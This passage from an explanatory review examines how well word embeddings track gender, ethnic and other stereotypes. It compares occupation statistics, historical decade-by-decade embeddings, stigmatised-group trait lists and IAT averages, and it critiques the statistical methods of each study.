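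Some names are also ordinary words, such as *Will*, so the researchers averaged the vectors of all the names and removed the 20 per cent furthest from the average. The rule does not use the census figures, so it does not favour names that fit the hypothesis. However, the correlation of 0.84 is for names with clean vectors, and would probably be lower for a random sample of names. The filter was also imperfect, since it kept *Robin*, *Dale* and *Jordan*, which have other meanings, and *Taylor*, *Morgan* and *Lee*, which are also surnames.

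Choosing names by bands also affects the correlation. If the fifty names were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the same noise in the vectors would give a correlation of only about 0.53 among names between 30 and 70 per cent, because there would be less variation to predict. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.90 therefore depend on the range of cases the researchers chose as well as on the vectors.

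The name test is easier to interpret than the occupation test. Someone who writes about a woman called Leslie will soon write *she*, so the pronouns near a name roughly reflect the proportions of women and men with that name who appear in text. The test shows that word vectors can record such proportions. With occupations, writers also use job titles for people they have never met, and the pronoun may then reflect the writer's assumptions.

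### Lower correlations in other studies

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* repeated the occupation test with 62 jobs, British employment statistics and GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. The correlation was 0.57, which is clearly above chance and well below 0.90. (The same paper later gives it as 53 per cent.)

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared 66 occupations in the Google News vectors with US figures for 2015. They used the log proportion, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of women. It is 0 for an evenly split job, 2.2 at 90 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent, so it widens the differences between jobs done almost entirely by one sex. The r² was 0.46. In the journal version of the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) replaced the log proportion with the percentage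 of women minus the percentage of men, and r² rose to 0.499.

Secondary accounts can easily confuse r with r². Durrheim and colleagues give the journal's result as r = .50, but 0.499 is r², and the correlation is its square root, 0.71. Comparing 0.50 with the original test's 0.90 makes the two studies seem to disagree more than they do. Each study in the table reported either r or r², and the other figure is calculated from it.

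| Researchers | Vectors | Compared with | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | GloVe, Common Crawl | US occupations | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | GloVe, Common Crawl | Names, 1990 census | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Garg and colleagues, journal | word2vec, Google News | US occupations | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | word2vec, Google News | US occupations, log proportion | 0.68 | 0.46 |
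| *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | UK occupations | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, Common Crawl | US occupations | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Garg and colleagues, preprint | GloVe, Wikipedia and newswire | US occupations | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The last two rows are the most troubling. Garg and colleagues offered them as further support, and both results are statistically significant, but they come from the same kind of vectors that gave 0.90 and 0.57 when other researchers used them. (GloVe's developers released more than one set of Common Crawl vectors, so the GloVe vectors may not match exactly.) Much of the difference must therefore come from the words and the formula.

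Only 22 of the original fifty occupations appear on Garg's list. Garg and colleagues took their occupations from census categories fixed in 1950 so that they could compare decades, which is why the list includes *blacksmith*, *postmaster* and *weaver*. It also includes *student* and *retired*, which are not really occupations. The word *secretary* shows how much the choice of list can matter. In the British study it was among the jobs most associated with men, and in the Google News vectors it headed the list of words that lay further towards men than the share of women predicted. This is probably because newspapers write mostly about secretaries of state and defence. Caliskan-Islam's list does not contain *secretary*.

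The formulas also differ. Garg and colleagues averaged twenty female words into one vector and twenty male words into another, then measured how much closer each occupation was to one than to the other. They used straight-line distance where the WEFAT uses cosine similarity, but this hardly matters, because their scores computed with the two measures correlated at 0.998 for occupations in Google News. Their score also leaves out the WEFAT's division by the standard deviation of each word's similarities to the gendered words, which could matter more in GloVe than in word2vec. The published results do not separate the effect of this division from the effect of the word list.

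A correlation also doesn't show whether a job split evenly between men and women scores near zero. When Garg and colleagues checked this, the fitted line in their preprint passed through the origin, but in the journal version an evenly split job lay very slightly closer to the male words.

The fit was weaker for ethnicity. Garg and colleagues used twenty common surnames for each group and compared occupations' scores with 2010 census data. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers. English has no pronouns that mark ethnicity, and surnames are much rarer than gendered pronouns. The method could not cover Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

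*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* extends the comparison from jobs to places. It used Twitter posts from 2018 for 51 US regions and 99 countries, and correlated the gender bias of each place's word vectors with 18 international and 5 US gaps in education, politics, economics and health. This design is useful because each place has its own text and its own statistics. But with 23 gaps, about one would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if the vectors held no information. Differences between places in how often people use the words could also affect the results, as they did in the regional study of racial animus.

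### Facts about jobs or beliefs about them

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described the occupation result as veridical information, meaning a true record of the labour market. If that is all it is, the match between the vectors and the IAT on gender and careers is less interesting, since both could simply reflect who does which job. But people's stereotypes of occupations also follow the facts, so a correlation with the facts cannot rule out that the vectors follow the stereotypes. Jobs where the stereotypes and the facts differ can help show which the vectors follow.

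Garg and colleagues had data for both. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had earlier asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States how strongly a stereotype links each occupation with men or women, and 44 of those occupations were on Garg's list. In the preprint the ratings alone accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in the vector scores, and the share of women (as a log proportion) for 41 per cent. The researchers then put both into one regression:

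vector score = a + b × rating + c × log proportion

Here b measures how the vector scores differ between jobs with the same share of women but different ratings, and c how they differ between jobs with the same rating but different shares of women. The ratings remained a strong predictor (p < 10⁻⁵), while the share of women no longer predicted the score (p > 0.2). Garg and colleagues concluded that the vectors align more closely with stereotypes than with actual employment.

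They also predicted the vector scores from the share of women in each job, and did the same for the ratings. The errors in the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.65, so jobs that people rated as more female than the share of women predicted also tended to have vectors that were more female than predicted. The main text of the journal version leaves out the joint regression and reports only this analysis, with a correlation of 0.811.

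This is the best evidence in these studies that vectors capture more than the make-up of the labour market. Its most serious weakness is that the two predictors overlap. The preprint's figures imply that ratings and log proportions correlated at roughly 0.8. At that level, the uncertainty around c is about 1.6 times what it would be if the two were unrelated, and there were only 44 occupations with which to separate their effects. A p-value above 0.2 therefore doesn't show that the share of women has no influence of its own.

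The journal's 0.811 is also hard to reconcile with its other results. The ratings alone gave an r² of 0.655, and the share of women alone gave 0.452. If all the regressions used the same occupations, an error correlation of 0.811 would require ratings and shares to correlate at either 0.38 or 0.96. Neither is close to the 0.8 that the preprint implies, and changing from log proportions to percentages seems unlikely to shift the correlation that much, so the 0.65 is the safer figure.

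The share of women may also predict the vectors less well than the ratings do because it is the noisier measure. Garg and colleagues matched census categories to single words by hand and counted chemists under both *chemist* and *scientist*. As they acknowledged, the news articles date from before 2015, while the employment figures describe 2015. People who rate *dentist* draw on years of meeting dentists and hearing about them, so their average rating may be a better estimate of the labour market when the articles appeared. In that case the ratings could be the better predictor in the regression even if the vectors encoded only facts.

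Some jobs fit the stereotype explanation better than others. Relative to the share of women in each job, the vectors for *nurse*, *housekeeper* and *librarian* were among those furthest towards women, and the vectors for *mechanic*, *carpenter* and *architect* were among those furthest towards men. This looks like an exaggeration of familiar stereotypes. But *sailor* and *judge* were also among those furthest towards women, which no common stereotype explains.

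The ratings come from one group of online workers, who may not represent the US population, as Garg and colleagues noted. Like the workers in the study by Swinger and colleagues, they reported the stereotype rather than their own beliefs. A second sample of raters would show how much b depends on who did the rating. It would not show whether stereotypes influence employment or the reverse, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that the two may reinforce each other. If a stereotype keeps women out of engineering, it partly determines the share of women in engineering, so holding that share constant also removes some of the stereotype's effect.

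## Measurements on text from different decades

Employment and stereotypes both changed over the twentieth century, so comparing text from different decades can test whether embeddings pick up the associations of the people who wrote it. If they do, vectors trained on text from 1910 should differ from vectors trained on text from 1990 in roughly the way that society did. The method could also help measure past stereotypes, which is otherwise difficult because nobody can give an IAT to the readers of 1910 and psychologists ran few surveys of stereotypes before the 1970s. James Zou, one of Garg's co-authors, described embeddings to Stanford News (2018) as a microscope for studying past stereotypes.

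### One embedding per decade

William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford University divided historical English text by decade and trained a separate set of vectors on each part. Garg and colleagues used nine of these sets, for 1910 to 1990, trained with word2vec's skip-gram method on text from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), who used vectors from the same project in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, report that each vector had 300 numbers, the training window covered four words on either side, and words that appeared fewer than 500 times got no vector.

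Garg and colleagues scored words with the same measure as in their Google News comparison, which they call the relative norm difference. It uses the averages of their twenty male and twenty female words, here called the men's vector and the women's vector. With every word vector scaled to length 1, the score of a word w is

score(w) = distance from w to the men's vector − distance from w to the women's vector

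so a positive score means that the word lies nearer the women's vector. (The journal article's prose describes the subtraction the other way round, but this order matches the formula in the preprint.) The average over a list of occupations shows which way the list leans as a whole. Here is an invented example in two dimensions, with the men's vector at (0.8, 0.6) and the women's at (0.6, 0.8).

| Word | Vector | Distance to men's vector | Distance to women's vector | Score |
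|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0, 1) | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| lawyer | (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.89 | −0.26 |

The average is −0.09, so these three occupations together lean towards men.

Rotating every vector in the example a quarter-turn anticlockwise moves *nurse* from (0, 1) to (−1, 0) and the women's vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), but the distance between them is still 0.63. Word2vec starts from random numbers, and its training depends only on inner products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The spaces for 1910 and 1990 may therefore lie at any angle to each other. Comparing the 1910 vector for *nurse* with the 1990 one is meaningless without first rotating one space to fit the other, a step called alignment. The score doesn't require alignment because it uses only distances within one decade.

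Scores from different decades could still be on different scales. For a word vector w of length 1 and a group vector v, the squared distance is 1 + |v|² − 2 w · v, where |v| is the length of v. The average of twenty vectors is shorter when they point in more varied directions, so a change in how similar the female words are to one another could shift every occupation's score. In their preprint, Garg and colleagues checked the spread of the words in each group and found it roughly steady over the century, except for a list of Russian surnames. This makes it unlikely that the trends come from the group vectors alone.

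### Occupations from 1910 to 1990

In every decade, the occupations' scores were significantly related to the census share of women in each occupation. The weakest r² was 0.123, a correlation of about 0.35, well below the r² of 0.499 for the Google News vectors. Occupations with equal numbers of men and women were somewhat closer to the male words in every decade.

The average score was negative throughout, meaning that the occupations were more closely associated with men. It moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of the same occupations rose. The average score for Asian surnames relative to White ones also tracked census data.

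This agreement between averages is weaker evidence than it looks on a graph. There are only nine points, and two series that both rise after 1950 will look similar even if they are unrelated. The evidence would be stronger if the occupations that gained the most women also moved furthest towards the female words.

The regressions give some reason for doubt. A single line fitted to all nine decades gave an r² of 0.236, and adding a separate term for each decade raised it to 0.298. Garg and colleagues took the small increase to mean that the relationship between scores and employment was stable. But in the preprint, the decade alone accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in women's share of occupations. If it still adds about 6 points once the scores are included, the scores capture little of the overall rise in women's employment. They mostly reflect differences between occupations,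 such as *nurse* and *engineer*, which one embedding would also show. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two versions of the analysis.

The preprint also claims that a given score meant the same thing in any decade, with −0.05 corresponding to a workforce that was about 12 per cent women. But its regression slopes fall from 47 in 1910 to 22 in 1990. If the lines pass through the origin, as the preprint says they approximately do, the same score corresponds to about 9 per cent women in 1910 and 25 per cent in 1990. Both slopes are uncertain, and one line for all decades predicted nearly as well as separate lines. That is weak evidence for a constant slope, though, because a wrong slope worsens predictions only slightly when the scores explain only a quarter of the variation.

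The lists of occupations closest to the female and male words contain both signal and noise. *Nurse* was the occupation closest to the female words in all nine decades, and *architect* was among the ten closest to the male words in all nine. But *dentist* was among the ten closest to the female words in seven decades, although very few American dentists were women for most of the century. The preprint warns against reading much into single words.

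### Adjectives and the surveys that can check them

Stereotypes are also about character, which the census doesn't measure, so Garg and colleagues turned to ratings of adjectives. The psychologists John Williams and Deborah Best had asked people in 1977, and again in 1990, how strongly they associated 300 adjectives with men or women. Garg and colleagues could use 230 of these, because the other 70 were too rare in the old text. They compared the 1977 ratings with vectors from the 1970s and the 1990 ratings with vectors from the 1990s. Both relationships were highly significant, but the lower r² was 0.095, a correlation of about 0.31. Garg and colleagues say that the vectors capture these stereotypes "although noisily", which seems fair.

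A second check uses surveys of Princeton University undergraduates from 1933, 1951 and 1969, in which students picked the traits they thought typical of ten ethnic and national groups. Garg and colleagues used only the answers about Chinese people, because Chinese surnames are distinctive and common enough in the text. The percentage of students who chose a trait predicted how close the trait's vector was to those of Chinese surnames in the same decade (r² = 0.146, p = 0.023). Changes in the percentages between 1933 and 1969 also predicted changes in this closeness (r² = 0.472, p = 0.014).

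The result on changes is the study's most valuable evidence on whether word vectors track human associations, because a general drift in the corpus would not shift the particular adjectives whose human ratings changed. But the sample is small, since an r² of 0.472 with a p-value of 0.014 implies about twelve adjectives, and they describe one group, as rated by students at one elite university.

### Breaks in the record and the events beside them

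To look for larger shifts, Garg and colleagues scored a longer list of adjectives in every decade and correlated each decade's scores with every other decade's. For gender, the decades formed two blocks, with a divide between the 1960s and the 1970s. If associations had changed gradually, the correlations would have fallen smoothly as the decades grew further apart. The change from the 1960s to the 1970s was larger than that between any other neighbouring decades (p < 10⁻⁴), and it coincided with the height of the women's movement in the United States.

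Some details fit that explanation. Adjectives for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, moved towards women by 0.005 per decade after 1960. At that rate, they would become neutral shortly after 2020. Adjectives for appearance did not move significantly. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but was outside the top hundred in 1990.

Other details suggest that the adjectives reflect topics as well as opinions. The ten adjectives closest to women in 1990 include *maternal*, *morbid*, *artificial* and *physical*, which probably come from medical writing. The 1980 list includes *masculine* because authors who discuss women's roles often write about masculinity too, although they were not, on average, describing women as masculine. Durrheim and colleagues describe a similar case. Rodman trained vectors on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with *equality* in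 the headline and found that *social* moved away from *equality* between 1855 and 1955. The shift matched the decline of *social equality* as a euphemism in writing about racial segregation, so it need not mean that interest in social equality fell.

Garg and colleagues represented Asian Americans with twenty surnames, most of them Chinese. In 1910 the adjectives closest to these names, compared with White surnames, included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel*. In 1990 they included *passive*, *sensitive* and *inhibited*. Garg and colleagues connect the later words with today's stereotypes of Asian Americans, though the 1990 list also has *haughty*, *dissolute* and *forceful*, which fit those stereotypes badly. The associations changed significantly between the 1950s and the 1960s (p = 0.011) and between the 1970s and the 1980s (p < 10⁻³). The first change coincides with the Immigration and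 Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a sharp rise in Asian immigration. Many of the people named Li or Chang in American books of 1910 were probably in China, so the change in adjectives may partly reflect a shift from writing about foreigners to writing about Americans.

Garg and colleagues again left out Black Americans, because the method cannot distinguish their surnames from those of White Americans. The historical results therefore do not cover the group at the centre of the best-known IAT on race.

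They also trained GloVe vectors on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005, in overlapping three-year windows. Throughout the period, words for Islam were closer to a list of terrorism words than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The word lists make it hard to interpret the gap as an attitude. The Islamic words include *emir*, *sultan*, *sheik* and *ayatollah*, titles that appear in news about governments and wars, while the Christian words include *baptism*, *gospel* and *salvation*. The terrorism list includes *military*, *soldier* and *war*. As with *foreigners* in the South African newspapers, accurate reporting alone could widen the gap.

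Matching breaks to events after the fact makes all of these explanations too easy to find. Nine decades have eight boundaries, and American history has a plausible event near every one. Garg and colleagues attributed the lack of a sharp break for Hispanic surnames to the lack of a single dominant event in Hispanic immigration, so their account could explain either outcome. They call the work exploratory and do not claim to have identified causes. However, the breaks fall at different times for gender, Asian surnames and Russian surnames (the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War), which counts in favour of the explanations because a change in the mix of texts would probably have affected all of the groups at once.

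### Two centuries of books and 58 stigmatised groups

Garg and colleagues had to choose their adjectives and occupations in advance. Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings from Google Books*, tried to draw the associations from the text itself. They used word vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999, based on about 850 billion words. For each of fourteen groups, including men, women, Black, White, Irish, rich, poor, fat and thin people, they measured how similar the group's labels were to 600 character traits and to a longer list of 14,000 words. They then subtracted the similarity for a comparison group and ranked the words by the difference.

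Using labels such as *Europeans* and *Caucasians* instead of surnames made it possible to include Black people. One problem is that *black* is also a colour, although adding or dropping a single label reportedly made little difference. Over the two centuries, the groups associated with the most negative traits were poor, Black, Hispanic and Irish people. Fat people were among the groups with the most positive associations, because early books linked fatness with prosperity and good humour.

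At least half of the top traits and words for a group changed from one decade to the next, but their average valence was generally stable. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler studied this pattern for 58 stigmatised groups, including homeless people and people with schizophrenia, in books from 1900 to 2000. For each decade, they found the ten traits closest to a group, out of 414, and averaged the traits' valence. To allow for changes in how pleasant a word was, they scored each trait within its own decade by comparing its similarity to 25 positive words with its similarity to 25 negative ones, as a WEAT does.

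Stable negativity and changing adjectives are compatible because the score is an average. Suppose that the traits for a group in 1900 are *lazy*, with an invented valence of −0.15, and *cruel*, at −0.11, and that in 2000 they are *sloppy*, at −0.12, and *hostile*, at −0.14. No word survives, but both averages are −0.13. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler classed 33 of the 58 groups as stable and found this happening in different degrees:

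- For 13 groups, the traits themselves were much the same. Mute people were linked with *silent*, *listless* and *dull* in both 1900 and 2000.
- For 10 groups, the words changed but the kind of criticism did not. Traits for Black people went from *coarse* and *reckless* to *sloppy* and *belligerent*, with no clear change in how warm or competent the traits were.
- For 10 groups, the criticism itself changed. Traits for criminals went from *harsh* and *cruel* to *inept* and *immature*.

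Across all 58 groups the average slope was −0.0030. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler treat this as no trend because it fell within a range around zero that they had set in advance as negligible, although the credible interval, from −0.0042 to −0.0017, was entirely below zero. If the slope is per decade, as its size suggests, it adds up to −0.03 over the century, which is 30% of the score for homeless people in 1900 (−0.10). All 25 groups whose scores clearly changed became more negative, which fits poorly with the proposal that society keeps its total negativity constant by transferring it from some groups to others.

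Part of the decline probably comes from words that changed meaning. The steepest fall was for people with HIV, whose traits in 1900 included *spiritual*, *artistic* and *helpful*. The virus was unknown until the 1980s, so the labels must have referred to something else. Gay people, whose traits in 1900 included *jolly* and *humorous*, also had one of the steeper falls. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler controlled for changes in meaning for the groups where they had data and still found stability overall.

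The trait lists contain a less obvious problem. *Suave* appears among the top ten traits in 2000 for 16 of the 58 groups, including gangs, blind people and the homeless, and for none in 1900. *Spiteful* appears for 25 groups in 2000. It is hard to believe that authors around 2000 thought the homeless suave. A more likely explanation is that these are uncommon adjectives whose vectors lie close to those of other uncommon words, including many group labels. The researchers checked whether the frequency of the labels affected their conclusions, but the published account mentions no such check for the traits. If rarity decides some of the top ten, the turnover in adjectives is partly an artefact, and so is the similarity in negativity between groups that share the same words. (Vectors trained on smaller collections also vary from run to run, which would add further turnover.)

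In Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, an article on a related study of 115 years of text, Charlesworth suggests that society can appear to make progress while hidden messages persist. The results are consistent with that, but they show only that these groups kept appearing near unpleasant traits in books.

### Books, films and public opinion

Google Books covers perhaps 4 to 6 per cent of all books ever published, and its share of scientific writing has grown, so a change in the mix of books could look like a change in attitudes. Both studies by Charlesworth and her co-authors repeated their analyses on COHA, which keeps a constant balance of fiction and non-fiction, with similar results. This addresses much of the concern about genre, although COHA has only about 410 million words, less than one per cent of the size of Google Books. Genre clearly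 matters for some questions, however. PsyPost's *A 120 year timeline of literature reveals distinctive patterns of invisibility* describes a study that counted how often books mentioned different groups. Asian women appeared more often than Asian men, and from the 1990s the gap was especially wide in non-fiction. Such counts affect how much text each group's vectors are based on, though they don't measure associations.

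Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021), in *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, trained word vectors on English subtitles from 700 popular Bollywood films and a matching set from Hollywood. They computed WEAT gender scores for 1950–69, 1970–99 and 2000–20, averaging five runs for each. The lean towards men fell over time in both industries and was smaller in Hollywood in every period. Garg and colleagues found a change in the same direction in books. The Bollywood scores depend on the translators' English as well as on the original dialogue.

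Surveys show a much larger decline in negative stereotypes of Black Americans than books do. In 1933, 75 per cent of the Princeton students said that Black Americans were lazy and 84 per cent that they were superstitious. When the survey was repeated between 2000 and 2007, the figures were 11 and 3 per cent. In books, the traits most closely associated with Black people remained about as negative throughout the twentieth century. The students may have become unwilling to admit to stereotypes, as some visibly were, so the books could be closer to people's private associations. Alternatively, authors may have changed their minds but continued to write about slavery, segregation and poverty, which keeps unpleasant words near the words for Black people.

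An implicit measure from the same years could help decide between these explanations, but the IAT dates from 1998 and most of the historical vectors stop around 2000. The longer study that Kellogg Insight describes runs to 2015, which allows at most 17 years of overlap.

Attitudes to gay people are a rare case where regular polls cover the same period as the text. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, studied the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015 with several measures, including the valence of the words nearest to group labels in an embedding. They found that descriptions of LGBTQ people became more humanising. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said gay or lesbian relations should be legal rose from 32 per cent in 1986 to 73 per cent in 2019.

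The newspaper and the polls show the same direction of change, while in the books the associations with gay people become more negative between 1900 and 2000. Both findings can be right because the books cover an earlier and longer period, including the years when *gay* meant cheerful. A change in the newspaper's wording also complicates its trend. The *New York Times* began to use *gay* in its own voice in 1987 and had confined *homosexual* to a few uses by 2013. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that *homosexual* had become much more strongly associated with dehumanising attitudes than *gay*. An editorial rule about which label to use can therefore change a label's neighbours, and a researcher who followed only one of the two words would get a different history.

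## Comparisons with people's attitudes across topics, languages and groups

The historical studies had few human scores to compare with their vectors, but present-day scores are plentiful. Project Implicit, a research organisation whose website lets visitors take IATs, has collected results from hundreds of thousands of people, on dozens of topics and in dozens of countries. Researchers can use these results to test whether associations that are stronger in people are also stronger in word vectors. The eight IATs in the *Science* paper were too few for that test. Researchers can also check whether populations with a stronger association write text that shows it more strongly.

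### Ninety-five topics

In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) used about 200,000 completed sessions on 95 IATs. Each test measured preference for one thing over another, such as dogs over cats, Coke over Pepsi or Denzel Washington over Tom Cruise. They averaged the D scores for each test and tried to predict the 95 averages from word2vec vectors trained on news. Each average came from about 2,000 sessions, so noise in the human scores can hardly explain a weak correlation.

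They began with a WEAT that used the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 1998 experiment. They left out the division by the standard deviation because it obscured differences between topics. The scores accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in the IAT averages, a correlation of 0.36.

They then tried to improve on the WEAT with a set of 13,915 common words that people had rated from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). If all vectors have length 1, the association score of a word w can be written as

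s(w) = w · (p − u)

where p is the average of the pleasant words' vectors and u the average of the unpleasant ones'. A WEAT therefore measures how far a word lies along one direction in the space, and a few dozen words fix that direction. Bhatia and Walasek's alternative, the Valence Estimation Model, learns the direction from all of the ratings. It looks for a constant c and a list of 300 weights b such that

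rating(w) ≈ c + b · w

and it penalises large weights, so that the fit does not chase the quirks of particular words. The prediction for an IAT is the difference between the estimated ratings of its two concepts. In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, let c be 5 and b be (3, −2). *Dogs*, at (0.6, 0.2), gets 5 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 6.4, and *cats*, at (0.5, 0.3), gets 5 + 1.5 − 0.6 = 5.9, so the model predicts a preference for dogs of 0.5.

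| Predictor of the average IAT score | r² | r |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, words from the 1998 experiment | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| WEAT, all rated words split into a pleasant and an unpleasant half | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Valence Estimation Model | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| People's self-reported preference | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Self-reported preference and the Valence Estimation Model together | 0.41 | 0.64 |

So the vectors carry graded information about how much people prefer one thing to another, and the original WEAT recovers only part of it. The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's correlation, 0.34 to 0.65, includes the WEAT's 0.36. Bhatia and Walasek also applied the model to the four tests of liking in the *Science* paper, where the correlation between predicted and human effects rose from 0.26 to 0.58. That increase is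 very weak evidence, because with only four points, unrelated measures produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.58 about 42 per cent of the time.

The model predicted people's results much better on IATs that showed them words (r² = 0.55) than on IATs that showed them pictures (r² = 0.12). Part of the reason is that Bhatia and Walasek had to look up a single label, such as *pepsi* or *old people*, in place of the pictures. With these labels, the model wrongly predicted a preference for Pepsi over Coke, probably because *coke* is also a drug and a fuel, and a preference for old people over young ones, which Bhatia and Walasek attribute to the rarity of the phrases. When they asked people to supply words for the picture tests, the overall r² rose from 0.26 to 0.32.

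The high agreement on word tests may have a second cause. An IAT that uses words and a word vector both depend on how people use those particular words, so some of the agreement could come from the shared material. *Skeptical* and *trusting* have different connotations, and a person sorting them quickly may respond to those connotations without having much of an attitude to sceptics. The picture tests reduce this overlap, but they also put the model at a disadvantage, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

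### What people say and what they do on the test

Project Implicit also asked its visitors eleven direct questions about each pair of concepts. Nine covered their own feelings, such as liking, warmth and gut reactions, and two covered the attitudes of other people or the culture. The Valence Estimation Model significantly predicted the answers to only three of the eleven questions. Its best result was for beliefs about cultural attitudes, with an r² of 0.13, half its r² for the IAT.

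Bhatia and Walasek concluded that language tracks implicit attitudes and not explicit ones. They supported this with a factor analysis, which groups measures by how closely they vary together. The personal questions formed one group, the two questions about other people a second, and the IAT and the model's predictions a third. They call this unequivocal evidence, which is too strong. In their own results, the IAT averages correlate about as well with self-reported preference (0.49) as with the text (0.51). The nine personal questions resemble one another so much that they would form their own group in almost any analysis, which would put the IAT in a different group.

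The more persuasive result is that text and self-report predict different parts of the IAT score. A regression on all eleven self-report questions had an adjusted r² of 0.26, and adding the model's predictions raised it to 0.37, so the text contains information about IAT scores that people do not report when asked. The model was also more accurate on topics where people feel cultural pressure to think a certain way. This fits the view that the IAT picks up associations common in a culture, whether or not the test-taker agrees with them. Bhatia and Walasek did not test a causal explanation for these results because 95 topics were too few to do so.

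Kurdi, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between implicit intergroup attitudes and beliefs*, looked for a similar divide in how people think about social groups. Psychologists who rely on questionnaires have treated liking a group as separate from believing something about it, such as that its members are smart. An influential theory, the stereotype content model, also holds that warmth and competence are separate dimensions of stereotypes. A group may seem kind but incapable, or capable but cold, so warmth and competence should be unrelated or even opposed.

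Durrheim and colleagues summarise a study in which Kurdi and colleagues scored 20 social categories, including professionals, unemployed people, Muslims and Christians, in vectors trained on 600 billion tokens of web text. They used paired word lists for good and bad, friendly and unfriendly, and smart and dumb. Groups that scored high on warmth also tended to score high on competence, both in the vectors and on IATs, which contradicted the theory.

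This agreement is unusual because it concerns how two associations relate to each other across groups, and it is also easy to produce. *Friendly* and *smart* are both pleasant words, and pleasant words have similar vectors, so a group that lies near one will usually lie near the other, even if writers distinguish carefully between the two. An IAT that pairs groups with *smart* and *dumb* may likewise mostly measure whether the person likes the group. The two measures could then agree because neither can separate competence from general approval. A better check would remove each group's overall pleasantness from the scores and compare what remained with people's beliefs.

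### Beliefs that come through and beliefs that do not

Most of the topics so far involve liking. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, covered a much wider range of beliefs. They asked 247 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk about 57 kinds of people, including *judge*, *daughter*, *thug*, *banker* and *toddler*, with 15 people rating each. There were seventeen dimensions:

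- three concerned feeling: good or bad, powerful or powerless, active or inactive;
- two were age and gender;
- five were the share of such people whom respondents thought to be White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Middle Eastern;
- seven were links with institutions such as family, medicine and the law.

They added three older surveys, one covering 654 kinds of people. They then measured the same beliefs in twelve public sets of word vectors, using several word lists to define each dimension and several formulas, including those of Garg and colleagues and of Swinger and colleagues. The correlation between vectors and surveys averaged 0.32 across all the combinations.

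That average includes results from choices that a careful researcher would avoid. For example, building the vectors' gender dimension from the wording of the survey question instead of *he* and *she* lowered the correlation for gender by about 0.5. The choice of vectors could lower a correlation by up to 0.35, and nine of the twelve sets gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension. The choice of formula made little difference. The correlation depended most on which belief was measured. It was highest for links with institutions, high for gender, and low for race and age. It was also higher for how good or powerful people seemed than for how active they seemed.

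Much of this pattern follows from how widely the survey answers were spread, just as the correlation for first names depended on the range of names chosen. With spread τ in people's beliefs and noise of size σ in the vectors on every dimension,

r = τ / √(τ² + σ²)

so a dimension on which beliefs vary as much as the noise gives a correlation of 0.71, and one on which they vary a third as much gives 0.32. Joseph and Morgan found that the variance of the survey answers on a dimension correlated at 0.91 with how well the vectors recovered it. People placed *mother* and *brother* far apart on gender but did not place most of the 57 kinds of people far apart on race. As Joseph and Morgan say, a list of strongly racialised and weakly gendered labels might have reversed the result. The weak figures for race therefore don't show that text lacks racial associations. They show that the differences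 in this list were mostly too small to stand out from the noise.

Joseph and Morgan also tested whether word vectors reproduce single beliefs. They took one label, such as *boy*, found all the labels that respondents clearly considered younger or older, and counted how many of those the vectors placed on the correct side. The vectors got 75 per cent right in the new survey and between 71 and 82 per cent in the older ones; guessing would give 50 per cent. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best combination of vectors, words and formula for each dimension, chosen after seeing the results. Accuracy was almost perfect for beliefs at the extremes and much less certain near the middle. Respondents thought *thug* and *criminal* had the highest shares of Black people (42 and 47 per cent), and the vectors ranked both labels perfectly on that dimension. They did worse on *liberal*,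 for reasons that Joseph and Morgan could not identify.

Joseph and Morgan quote correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity from Garg and colleagues, but these figures match the r² values in that study. The correlations are about 0.81 and 0.38, so the correlation is still higher for gender, but by less than the quoted figures suggest.

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, found a similar limit when they used labour statistics instead of survey beliefs. They used GloVe vectors trained on the Common Crawl to sort 143 occupations by two characteristics at once, for example into jobs of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the result with 2022 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sorting was correct for 57 per cent of occupations by gender and race, 47 per cent by gender and class,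 and 51 per cent by race and class.

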